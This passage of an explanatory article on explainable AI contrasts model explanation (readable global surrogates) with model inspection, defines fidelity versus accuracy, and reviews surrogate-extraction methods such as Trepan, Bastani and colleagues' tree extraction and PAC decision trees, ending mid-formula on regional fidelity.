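# Model explanation and model inspection: two ways to explain opaque machine learning systems

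## Two ways to explain an opaque model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of ways to help people understand what machine learning models do. Many models in use are too complex for anyone to read, and companies keep others secret. One way to explain such a model, called model explanation, is to build a second, readable model that imitates it over all its inputs. The other way, called model inspection, is to measure some property of the opaque model without building a second one, such as how its output changes with one input, and present the result as a plot, a score or a description. For a bank's loan model, model explanation might produce a page of rules that grant and refuse almost the same loans, while model inspection might produce a curve of the refusal rate against the applicant's income.

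In *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) named the two approaches model explanation and model inspection, and sorted several dozen published methods under these and two related headings. Their scheme is still the clearest statement of the difference, although later researchers, including some of the original six, have moved away from it.

### Features, classifiers and readable models

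The models discussed here are functions that take a description of a case and return an output. Each variable in the description, such as a person's age or the country that issued a payment card, is a feature. A model whose output is one of a fixed set of labels is a classifier. Developers produce a classifier by running a learning algorithm on training data, which are past cases with their correct labels, and check it on cases they held back.

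Suppose a shop uses a classifier to screen card payments. The classifier has two features, the card country and the delivery country, and each is either home or foreign. It passes a payment when both are home or both are foreign, and blocks it otherwise.

| Card country | Delivery country | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | Pass |
| Home | Foreign | Block |
| Foreign | Home | Block |
| Foreign | Foreign | Pass |

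The screen has only four possible inputs, so anyone who can run it can list its whole behaviour in a minute. Listing becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, and even a single feature such as income has a long list of possible values.

Researchers generally accept three kinds of model as readable, according to Guidotti and colleagues: decision trees, rules and linear models. A decision tree is a chart of tests on features. The reader starts at the top, or root, and follows the branch for each answer until reaching an end point, or leaf, that carries a label. A tree for the payment screen tests the card country at the root and the delivery country on each of the two branches below, which makes four leaves. Every path from root to leaf is an if-then rule. A rule list puts such rules in a fixed order, and the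 first rule whose conditions hold determines the output. For the payment screen, the list could pass a payment if both countries are home, otherwise pass it if both are foreign, and otherwise block it. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the sign and size of a weight show the direction and strength of the feature's effect on the output.

A decision tree assigns each case to exactly one leaf, but two rules in an unordered set can both apply to a case and give it different labels. Ordering the rules removes the conflict, but a reader then needs the first four rules to interpret the fifth correctly. Researchers commonly use a model's size as a rough proxy for how hard it is to understand, measuring the depth of a tree, the number of conditions in a rule or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Guidotti and colleagues complained that nobody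 had seriously tried to measure how comprehensible an explanation is to people.

### What makes a model a black box

A black box is a model whose reasoning people cannot follow, because it is hidden or because it is too complex. In their published survey, Guidotti and colleagues likewise describe the internals as either unknown to the observer or "known but uninterpretable by humans".

COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, is opaque in the first way, because its maker, Northpointe, treats it as a trade secret. Journalists at ProPublica found that it rated Black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) list this case alongside a model that is opaque in the second way, an image classifier that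 separated wolves from husky dogs. It was accurate, but it recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background. That flaw could have gone unnoticed even if nothing about the network was secret. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) make the same point about diagnostic models in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*: a doctor who looked inside one would find millions of weights and still not understand how it worked.

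A secret model may be quite simple, like the payment screen. In that case a short, readable copy exists, and the analyst has to find it without seeing inside the model. With a very large model, however, the analyst may have every weight and still not know whether such a copy exists.

Opacity also depends on the audience. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define it separately for developers, experts in the field of application and lay users, so the same model can be transparent to developers and opaque to the other two groups. Even a model meant to be readable, such as a rule list about laboratory values, may be clear to a physician and useless to the patient.

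### The four problems

Guidotti and colleagues separated explaining an existing black box from building a readable model from the start. They called the second task transparent design and divided the first into three problems: model explanation, outcome explanation and model inspection. The four raise different questions about the payment screen.

| Problem | Question about the payment screen | Form of the answer |
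|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | By what rule does the screen decide every payment? | A tree or rule list that gives an output for any payment |
| Model inspection | Does the card country affect the output, and by how much? | A curve, score or description |
| Outcome explanation | Why did the screen block this customer's payment? | Reasons for that one decision |
| Transparent design | Can the shop train a readable screen on its own records instead? | A new readable classifier |

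The definitions of model explanation and model inspection are nearly identical in form. Write $b$ for the black box, $D$ for a dataset of inputs with their labels, and $f$ for the explanation method. Then

$$\text{model explanation:}\quad f(b, D) = c$$

$$\text{model inspection:}\quad f(b, D) = v$$

Both approaches start from the same materials. Model explanation produces a predictor $c$, called the global surrogate, which accepts any input that the opaque model $b$ accepts. It has to imitate $b$ across all of these inputs, and people have to be able to understand its logic. Model inspection produces a visual or textual representation $v$ of how $b$ works or why it gives some predictions more readily than others. A typical example is a partial dependence plot, which shows the average output of $b$ against the value of one feature. Given a new payment, $c$ returns pass or block, but a plot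 on its own can't make a prediction.

An analyst can therefore test any surrogate in an obvious way, by running $b$ and $c$ on the same inputs and counting the disagreements. The definition of inspection includes no such test, so anyone reading the plot needs another reason to believe that it represents $b$ fairly.

Outcome explanation is a narrower task than model explanation because it gives the reasons for only a single prediction. A widely used method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It generates random variants of the input, runs the black box on them, gives the most weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. As Pedreschi and colleagues explain, the method assumes that the boundary between one output and the other has a good chance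 of being simple near any given point, even though it may be very complicated over all the data. LIME therefore builds a readable predictor, but one that is meant to match $b$ only near one input.

Transparent design involves no black box. The learner takes the dataset $D$ and returns a readable $c$. This $c$ can look exactly like a surrogate; both might be trees of the same depth over the same features, for example. But its developers train it to give the true labels, whereas a surrogate has to give the labels that $b$ gives, including the wrong ones.

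### Fidelity and accuracy

That difference in standard is the difference between accuracy and fidelity. Take $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let the bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ equal 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. For any model $m$, whether $b$ or $c$,

$$\text{accuracy}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[\,m(x_i) = y_i\,]$$

and for a surrogate $c$ of the black box $b$,

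$$\text{fidelity}(c, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[\,c(x_i) = b(x_i)\,].$$

Fidelity is calculated the same way, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. Guidotti and colleagues describe the black box in this role as an oracle, and they allow scores other than the simple share, provided that the outputs of $b$ serve as the right answers. Suppose the payment screen correctly blocks or passes 90 of 100 payments. A surrogate that agrees with the screen on all 100 has a fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.9. Correcting the surrogate's ten mistakes would raise its accuracy to 1 but lower its fidelity to 0.9, making it a better fraud detector but a worse account of what the screen does.

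Both numbers depend on the set of inputs used to compute them. The same surrogate can score well on last year's payments but badly on types of payment that are rare in last year's records.

### Scope and access

The four problems also differ in scope. An explanation is global if it covers the whole logic of a model and all its possible outputs, and local if it covers a single decision. Model explanation is global by definition and outcome explanation is local by definition, but inspection can be either. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a local surrogate has to match the model only near one point, while a global one covers the whole domain and may smooth away regions where the model behaves quite differently.

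The other distinction is how much access to the model a method needs. An analyst with query access can run the black box on chosen inputs and see the outputs, but not the internals. Guidotti and colleagues call a method generalizable if it needs only query access, because it then works on any kind of model, even if it was designed for one kind. Trepan, a 1996 method that builds a decision tree from a neural network's outputs, is generalizable. Other methods need the internals. One converts a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, into rules by using the boundary itself, so it does not work on other types of model. The older literature on rule extraction calls the first group pedagogical and the second decompositional.

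An outsider may have even less than query access. Pedreschi and colleagues mention cases in which the analyst has only a fixed sample of past decisions, or does not know about some of the features the model uses. A fixed sample of the payment screen's decisions might include no payment with both a foreign card and a home delivery address, and the data alone would not be enough to determine how the screen treats such a payment.

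Access and approach are independent. Inspection can use queries, as partial dependence does, or internals, as when researchers record which neurons of a network respond to which inputs. An analyst can also pursue both approaches at once. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited models that predict patients' outcomes, using only queries in 96 runs and with access to the internals in 6 white-box runs. Every reply had to contain both a surrogate $c$, written as a formula with linear terms, thresholds and products of pairs of features, and a list $v$ of specific problems, such as a subgroup of patients with distorted predictions or an input whose effect contradicted medical knowledge.

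### Where the classification blurs

The preprint of the 2018 survey lists 22 methods under model explanation, 7 under outcome explanation, 13 under inspection and 12 under transparent design. Some of the methods don't fit the definition of the category they are listed under.

Three of the 22 model explanation methods return the importance of features. One, by Lou and colleagues, fits a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. This model makes predictions, so including it is defensible. The case for including the other two is weaker. GoldenEye shuffles values in the data to find which features, and which groups of features, a classifier relies on, and it returns a list of those groups. The third method, by Tolomei and colleagues, uses the internals of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) to recommend changes that would turn a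 negative prediction into a positive one. Guidotti and colleagues count these recommendations as the readable global predictor, which is a loose use of "predictor" because the recommendations do not give an output for every new input.

Conversely, the inspection group includes methods that seem to belong under explanation. Integrated gradients, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output of a neural network, is classed under inspection, though it explains single predictions. TreeView's placement is odder. It divides a deep network's feature space into groups, clusters the data within them, trains a random forest to predict the cluster labels, and finally draws a single decision tree that approximates the network, which the survey itself describes as a surrogate tree. The transparent design group also includes a method that doesn't fit. This method, by Kononenko and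 colleagues, uses game theory to explain individual predictions of any black box and doesn't design a transparent model.

The trouble seems to come from sorting methods by two criteria at once, the question a method addresses and the kind of object it returns. The second criterion gives cleaner results. A method belongs to model explanation if its output can give a prediction for any new input, and to inspection if its output is a plot, a score or a description. TreeView then moves to model explanation, GoldenEye to inspection, and integrated gradients remains a local form of inspection.

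Even this line can be crossed with some extra work. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn the products of inspection into predictors. They read the effect of each feature off a set of partial dependence curves, add the effects together, and compare the sum with the black box's output on data that was not used to make the curves. With an additional averaging step, they do the same for LIME and for SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. They reason that anyone with an accurate account of each feature's role should be able to reconstruct the black box's outputs from that account. They tested this on 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, and which explanation did best depended on whether the features were statistically related. A plot can therefore carry a good deal of predictive information. But someone still has to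 build the predictor by adding the effects, and Selbæk and Hammer use it only to evaluate explanations, not as a model for use. Adding separate effects also cannot reproduce a rule in which the effect of one feature depends on another, such as the one the payment screen follows.

### What later surveys did with the division

Three of the six researchers behind the 2018 survey dropped inspection as a class within three years. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) recall the old scheme, then sort methods along three axes: readable by design or explained afterwards, global or local, and tied to one type of model or usable on any. Within these they group methods by what the user receives, such as rules, feature importance, prototypes or highlighted parts of an image. In his 2025/26 lecture slides, *Explainability*, Guidotti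 teaches the same three axes and keeps the 2018 definition of a black box. The newer scheme is more practical for someone choosing a tool, and it avoids the question of where integrated gradients belongs. But it still leaves room for disagreement, since Bodria and colleagues label Trepan as specific to one type of model, while the 2018 table and the 2025/26 slides both list it as usable on any.

The three axes do not show whether the user gets a model that can make predictions. A global surrogate and a partial dependence plot are both global, come after training and work on any model, although only the surrogate can make predictions. *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* includes them in a single definition, under which a global explanation may consist of parts of the model or an approximation of the whole.

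Other recent work keeps the distinction, often under different names. Hatherley and colleagues retain all four problems from 2018 in their account of medical AI. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) separates inherently interpretable models, surrogate models and feature attribution, which roughly correspond to transparent design, model explanation and part of inspection. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses "model explanation" in a second sense, for an explanation that also covers how the training data and background knowledge gave rise to the model. That is a separate subject, because a perfect surrogate of the payment screen would show which payments the screen blocks but not what in the shop's records led to that rule.

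Afroogh and colleagues also distinguish between building a second model and measuring variable importance, but they object to the first approach. They argue that if the second model were completely faithful to the original, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. A surrogate is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had made a similar argument in 2019. Hatherley and colleagues quote her as writing that with a completely faithful explanation, "one would not need the original model in the first place".

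The argument has some force against a company that runs an opaque model when a readable one would do the same job, but less against explanation in general. A customer whose payments keep failing does not run the shop's screen and cannot replace it, but could learn everything about which payments get through from an exact copy of its rule. The screen would then no longer count as a black box, but that would mean the explanation had succeeded. Hatherley and colleagues respond differently, by defending inexact explanations. They point out that people learn from scientific models and idealizations even though these are also false in their details. They cite an experiment in which inexact explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in the input. How much people can learn from an inexact surrogate depends on where and by how much it departs from the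 black box, which depends on how the analyst built it.

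## Building a readable surrogate by querying the model

An analyst who can query a black box can train a surrogate much like any other classifier, except that the black box supplies the labels. Producing labelled data therefore takes little effort. A hospital with records of 300 patients can generate 100,000 more artificial records and run its model on each. The analyst mainly has to decide which inputs to generate and how large the readable model may be.

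### How Trepan grows a tree

The best-known early method of this kind for neural networks is Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Trepan was designed to avoid a weakness of ordinary tree learning, which divides a fixed set of training cases among more and more branches. If 300 patients split evenly at every test, only about 19 remain at each node after four tests, too few to choose the next test reliably. Trepan generates new inputs wherever too few training cases remain.

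Trepan first runs the network on all the training cases and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. To split a leaf, Trepan collects the conditions on the path from the root, such as "over 60" and "does not smoke", generates random inputs that satisfy all of them, and runs the network on these inputs too. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs at a leaf, real and generated combined, before choosing a split.

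Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. Trepan instead gives each leaf $N$ a score and splits the leaf with the highest one:

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

Here $\text{reach}(N)$ is the estimated share of all inputs that reach leaf $N$, and $\text{fidelity}(N)$ is the share of those inputs for which the leaf's label matches the network's output. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get a different label from the tree than from the network. A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% and matches on half of them scores 0.05, so Trepan splits the second leaf first.

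Each split has the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions". One split might send a patient left if at least two of three conditions hold: high blood pressure, age over 60 and smoking. An ordinary tree needs five tests to express the same rule. To find a split, Trepan starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time. With each addition, it either keeps $m$ the same or raises it by one, searching for the version that best separates the network's outputs.

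A leaf stays a leaf if nearly all the inputs that reach it probably get the same output. Let $p$ be the true share of the most common output there. Trepan requires the probability that $p < 1 - \varepsilon$ to be below $\delta$, and Craven and Shavlik set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.05. Craven (1996), in his doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, worked out how many inputs this takes if every one of them gets the same output:

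$$m_L = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, $z$ is 1.645, so the test requires 52 inputs without an exception. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit set by the user, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on heart disease diagnoses, votes in the US Congress and two sets of DNA sequences. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to train ordinary decision trees on the true labels. The accuracy and fidelity figures below come from cases they held back from training.

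| Dataset | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Average splits in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On every dataset, Trepan's tree was less accurate than the network but more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the data alone, although the difference from C4.5 was not statistically significant on the promoter data. Trepan's trees were also smaller. On the protein-coding data, C4.5's tree had 155 splits and Trepan's had ten, though those ten splits contained 36 conditions in total.

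These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks had at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. In a survey of methods that combine neural networks with decision trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) doubt that the approach carries over to deep networks, because a set of rules with limited expressive power can hardly approximate one. Some of the researchers they cover instead add a penalty during training that favours networks a small tree can imitate. This makes extraction easier but the network somewhat less accurate.

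### Which inputs to generate

The simplest way to generate inputs is to draw them uniformly from all the inputs the model accepts. Craven considered this reasonable if the tree is meant to match the network equally well everywhere. But he expected that for many problems no short tree could do that, so he designed Trepan to concentrate on inputs that resemble the training data. Trepan estimates how often each value of a feature occurs in that data, then draws a value for each feature separately.

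Drawing each feature separately can produce combinations that never occur in the real data. Suppose that in 90% of a shop's past payments both the card and the delivery address were from the home country, and in the other 10% both were foreign. If the two features are drawn separately, each generated payment has a 0.9 probability of a home-country card and, independently, a 0.9 probability of a home-country address. About 18% of the generated payments will therefore pair a home-country card with a foreign address or the reverse, though none of the shop's past payments did.

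The invented combinations help with the payment screen, because the screen blocks only mixed payments and a tree built from past payments alone would pass everything. With a more complicated model they can do harm, because a tree with only 15 splits may use several of those splits to describe how the model handles cases that never arise.

Craven found both effects when he removed parts of Trepan and measured fidelity again on six datasets. Without generated inputs, fidelity fell clearly on three of them, including the heart disease data, but rose from 89.3% to more than 95% on a telephone dataset. The features in that dataset depended on one another in known ways, and Craven concluded that Trepan's generated inputs had been misleading. Uniform sampling lowered fidelity on three datasets, most of all on the telephone data. Trepan also re-estimates the frequencies at nodes further down the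 tree, so that it can, for example, draw blood pressure for the over-60s from the over-60s in the data. This made almost no difference to fidelity, although it should capture some of the dependencies between features.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) also compared real and random inputs, using neural networks trained on medical data. It searched for rule sets that imitate a network, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The search was run once on the network's outputs for real patients and once on its outputs for random values within each feature's range. The rule sets from random inputs were less accurate on real patients in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. On one version of the heart disease data, accuracy was 0.876 with real inputs and 0.833 with random ones. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the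 network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rule sets copied its mistakes there. A faithful rule set has to copy those mistakes, but the lower accuracy matters if users can read only a few rules and want to know how the network treats realistic patients.

### Sampling at every node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate inputs at each node, but from a model of the data that can preserve some relationships between features. They fit a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own bell curve for every feature. One cluster might hold mostly young patients with few diagnoses and another mostly older patients with many. The method picks a cluster first and then draws each feature separately within it, so a generated patient of 75 is likely to have the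 diagnoses of an older person.

At a node deep in the tree, the method needs inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that node. It multiplies each cluster's weight by the share of the cluster that meets the conditions, then picks a cluster at random using the new weights. It draws each feature from a bell curve cut off at the permitted limits, so every input reaches the node. Born-again trees, an earlier method, draw inputs from the whole distribution and discard those that fail the conditions. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, that method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 usable inputs.

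Bastani and colleagues use ordinary splits on one feature and choose the one that most reduces the mixture of outputs. For a black box with two outputs, the impurity of a node $N$ is

$$H(N) = \Pr[N]\,\bigl(1 - p_1^2 - p_2^2\bigr)$$

where $\Pr[N]$ is the probability that an input reaches the node, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two outputs among the inputs that do. The gain of a split is the impurity of the node minus the impurities of its two children. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain and stops early if that gain is zero.

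### A surrogate for the payment screen

The payment screen is an awkward case for this rule. Suppose that all four combinations of card country and delivery country are equally common. Half the payments pass, so the impurity at the root is $1 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. After a split on the card country, each branch receives half the payments, and the screen still passes half of those. Each branch then has an impurity of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, and the gain is

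$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0.$$

A tree with only this split must give each branch a single label. Either label is wrong for half the payments in the branch, so the tree's fidelity is 50%. Splitting each branch again on the delivery country produces four leaves, one for each combination, and raises fidelity to 100%. The first split is necessary but has no gain by itself, so an algorithm that calculated the gains exactly would stop at the root.

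In practice the algorithm estimates the gains from a random sample, which almost never divides exactly evenly. Which country the tree tests first is then a matter of chance, and the second level completes the rule. This works less well if the screen also receives 50 irrelevant features, because the tree may just as easily test one of those first.

Trepan's more complex splits can avoid this problem. The split "at least 2 of: home card, home address" separates the payments with two home countries from the rest, and its gain is greater than zero. Fidelity after that split is 75%. Craven knew that stopping early can miss a split that only becomes useful after further splits. He reported that Trepan did not seem to have this problem in his experiments, and suggested that its more complex splits were the reason.

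### Fidelity and stability

Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard algorithm that generates no inputs of its own, on all 12 combinations of dataset and black box tested. For classification, the researchers treated the black box's outputs as correct and measured fidelity with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Active sampling raised the score from 0.818 to 0.900 for a prostate cancer random forest trained on a dataset of only 97 patients, but only from 0.945 to 0.957 for a breast cancer forest.

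Because the generated inputs are random, two runs of the same method on the same black box can return different trees. A user who sees only one of them may take its first split as a fact about the model. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest and measured how often nodes in matching positions tested the same feature at the same threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, the nodes matched 52% of the time on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%, so about a third of the nodes in their trees still differed between extractions.

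They also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. The proof assumes that two splits never tie for the largest gain. That assumption fails on the payment screen, where the two countries tie at zero. The theorem doesn't cover how closely the limiting tree matches the black box, which depends on the size of the tree and how well single-feature tests suit the model.

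Bastani and colleagues also trained rule lists and decision sets (unordered collections of rules) to imitate their black boxes. The trees had higher fidelity than both, but the comparison was not quite even because the other two methods need continuous features cut into intervals, which turned the four inputs of one task into 28. The decision-set algorithm also could not handle a medical task with hundreds of features. The rule list was shorter than the tree, but in a user study people understood the tree at least as well.

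### The diabetes model

That medical task produced the best evidence that a surrogate can reveal something worth knowing. The black box was a random forest that labelled patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Bastani and colleagues trained and tested it on 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 384 features covering diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes.

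The extracted tree had 31 nodes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it unexpectedly predicted a low risk of diabetes for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and a high risk for the rest. A physician confirmed that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with one of them had probably seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor may have advised them on how to lower their risk. Patients who had not seen a doctor may not have known that they were at risk.

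The records fit this account, since patients in the same group with no previous visit had a significantly higher risk than those with one. Bastani and colleagues also found the pattern in the forest itself, so it was not an artifact of the tree. The physician's explanation of the cause remains a hypothesis, but a clinic that relied on the forest might withdraw preventive care from the patients whose low risk depended on that care.

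Scoring each feature's influence over all patients, a common form of inspection, would have missed the problem. When Bastani and colleagues did this, none of the diagnoses in this part of the tree was among the 40 most influential features. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk overall (0.008), but a negative one (−0.098) among patients over 50 with high cholesterol. A tree can show such an effect because each branch describes a subgroup, whereas a single score for the whole population averages it out.

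The same method exposed a flaw in a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller's action depended on the cart's position, which should make no difference. The simulation always started the cart in a similar place, so the controller may fail if the cart starts somewhere else.

### Extraction with a statistical guarantee

A measured fidelity of 95% on 100 test inputs may be partly luck. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) calculate how many queries are enough to guarantee a chosen fidelity with a chosen probability. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user sets the largest acceptable share of disagreements, $\varepsilon$, and the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, $\delta$.

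The basic argument is short. Take a tree that disagrees with the black box on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The probability that it nevertheless agrees on $m$ inputs drawn at random is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the analyst is choosing among $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible trees, the probability that any such bad tree passes is at most $|\mathcal{H}|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

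$$m \ge \frac{\ln |\mathcal{H}| + \ln (1/\delta)}{-\ln (1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For trees with three splits over 22 features, Ozaki and colleagues set $|\mathcal{H}|$ at $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this inequality gives 119 queries, while their own formula gives 124. Their formula also covers trees that make a few mistakes on the sample, but these need more queries, 204 for up to five mistakes and 349 for up to 15. Any tree that meets the condition has a fidelity of at least 80%, with 90% confidence, on inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

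The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees, so stricter guarantees are practical. By the same inequality, a fidelity of 99% would take about 2,600 queries. Finding a small tree that fits the sample is harder. Ozaki and colleagues assume that the black box is equivalent to one of the candidate trees, so a perfect fit exists. That is rarely true when the black box is a large model and the tree has three splits. If the best tree makes too many mistakes on the sample, the guarantee does not apply.

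The TREPAC algorithm was tested on four versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The models had to fill in "he" or "she" in a sentence that gave a person's birth period, place of birth and occupation. TREPAC produced decision trees with between 3 and 18 splits, in which occupation mattered most. The most common rule in the trees was that a nurse is a woman.

The experiment shows that the calculation works, but a guarantee was unnecessary there because the template allows only 360 different sentences. Running each model once on every sentence would have given the exact fidelity of any tree, with fewer queries than the 546 in the study's largest sample. TREPAC also draws all its inputs at the start, so unlike Trepan, it can't draw more for a node that needs them. Ozaki and colleagues would like to add this ability, but they point out that sampling within a branch changes the distribution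 the guarantee depends on.

### Surrogates of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison covers surrogates of random forests. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on 67 real datasets and 11 simulations, and found that no method was best at everything. They kept most of the surrogates small by requiring every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases, or by similarly limiting the number of conditions.

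For classification, inTrees agreed best with the forests on average. It takes rules from the forest's own trees, so it needs access to the internals. The next two were CTree and OC-CART, which need only the forest's outputs. OC-CART is an ordinary tree trained on those outputs, and CTree chooses its splits with statistical tests. In the classification simulations, all three used between five and nine decisions. For numerical outputs, SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of 28 datasets. It needs few splits, but every leaf contains a small model with its own coefficients, so it is harder to read than an ordinary tree with the same number of splits.

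Mairhöfer and colleagues compare the methods by rank, so "best" does not mean a particular percentage of agreement. The methods that rely on the forest's outputs were trained only on its outputs for the training cases, so the comparison does not show how much generated inputs would have improved them.

One simulation used the payment screen's rule, with 18 irrelevant features added to the two that matter. RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules and linear terms, agreed best with the forest, closely followed by inTrees and by ART, which builds a new tree to resemble those in the forest. But RuleFit did not use the same features as the forest, so its high agreement was a poor guide to what the forest relied on.

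When the black box is itself a tree or forest, it can be copied exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents TRA, an algorithm that recovers such a model through queries and certifies that the copy agrees with it on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this equivalence from fidelity on a finite sample, which is all that Trepan provides. TRA needs more than ordinary query access, because each query must return a counterfactual, a nearby input for which the model gives a different output. An exact copy of a large forest may also be too big to read.

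The most compact recent surrogates of neural networks are the rule sets from *NeuroRule*. When Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded only agreement with the network in their search for rules, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset. When they also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14. The shorter rule sets were about as accurate as the longer ones, and their accuracy was often close to the network's.

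Kodavanti and colleagues, however, report accuracy rather than fidelity. On breast cancer cases with unusual feature values, their short rule sets were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%. The researchers present this as a success, and it may be one for diagnosis. But a gap of 16.6 percentage points means that the rule sets disagreed with the network on at least 16.6% of these cases, so their fidelity was at most about 83%.

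## What a surrogate's agreement score shows and misses

A surrogate that agrees with its black box on 83% of inputs counts as a model explanation under the 2018 definition, and so does one that agrees on 60%. Guidotti and colleagues require the surrogate $c$ to mimic the black box $b$, but they set no minimum fidelity. Their definition also includes a function $\varepsilon$ that turns the surrogate into something people can read, such as a set of rules $E$:

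$$\varepsilon(c) = E$$

These rules have to convey the logic behind $c$. The definition doesn't require $b$ to follow the same logic, so only fidelity links the rules to $b$, the model people want to understand.

Later researchers have not agreed on a minimum either. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) describes a way to train neural networks so that small trees can imitate them. The trees had an average fidelity of 89%, which the paper describes as enough to trust them "in most cases", though it leaves the right level to the user and the field. It also calls perfect fidelity undesirable, because a network that always agreed with its tree would have no advantage over the tree. The network should disagree with the tree on difficult cases, but those may be the cases a user most wants explained.

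### Common cases can hide rare ones

Suppose that the card country and the delivery country match in 90% of a shop's payments, and that the screen blocks the other 10%, where they differ. The rule "always pass" has a fidelity of 90%, although it misses every blocked payment. A customer whose payment was blocked would learn nothing from it. If the analyst tests the same rule on equal numbers of all four combinations of countries, its fidelity drops to 50%.

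One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this as a measure for unbalanced data. "Always pass" scores 100% on passed payments and 0% on blocked ones.

Another is to compare the surrogate with a trivial one. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, borrows the idea from weather forecasting, where a forecast has skill only if it beats a simple reference. Let $D(c,b)$ be the mean squared difference between the outputs of $c$ and $b$, and let $r$ be the reference. Then

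$$\text{skill}(c; r) = 1 - \frac{D(c,b)}{D(r,b)}.$$

With "pass" coded as 1 and "block" as 0, $D$ is the share of disagreements. If the reference is "always pass", which disagrees with the screen on 10% of payments, a surrogate with 95% fidelity has a skill of 0.5, one with 90% has a skill of 0, and one with 85% has a skill of −0.5.

Even a surrogate with high skill can fail in a small region. If the analyst divides the inputs into regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the total disagreement is a weighted average,

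$$D(c,b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[A_k]\, D_k(c,b),$$

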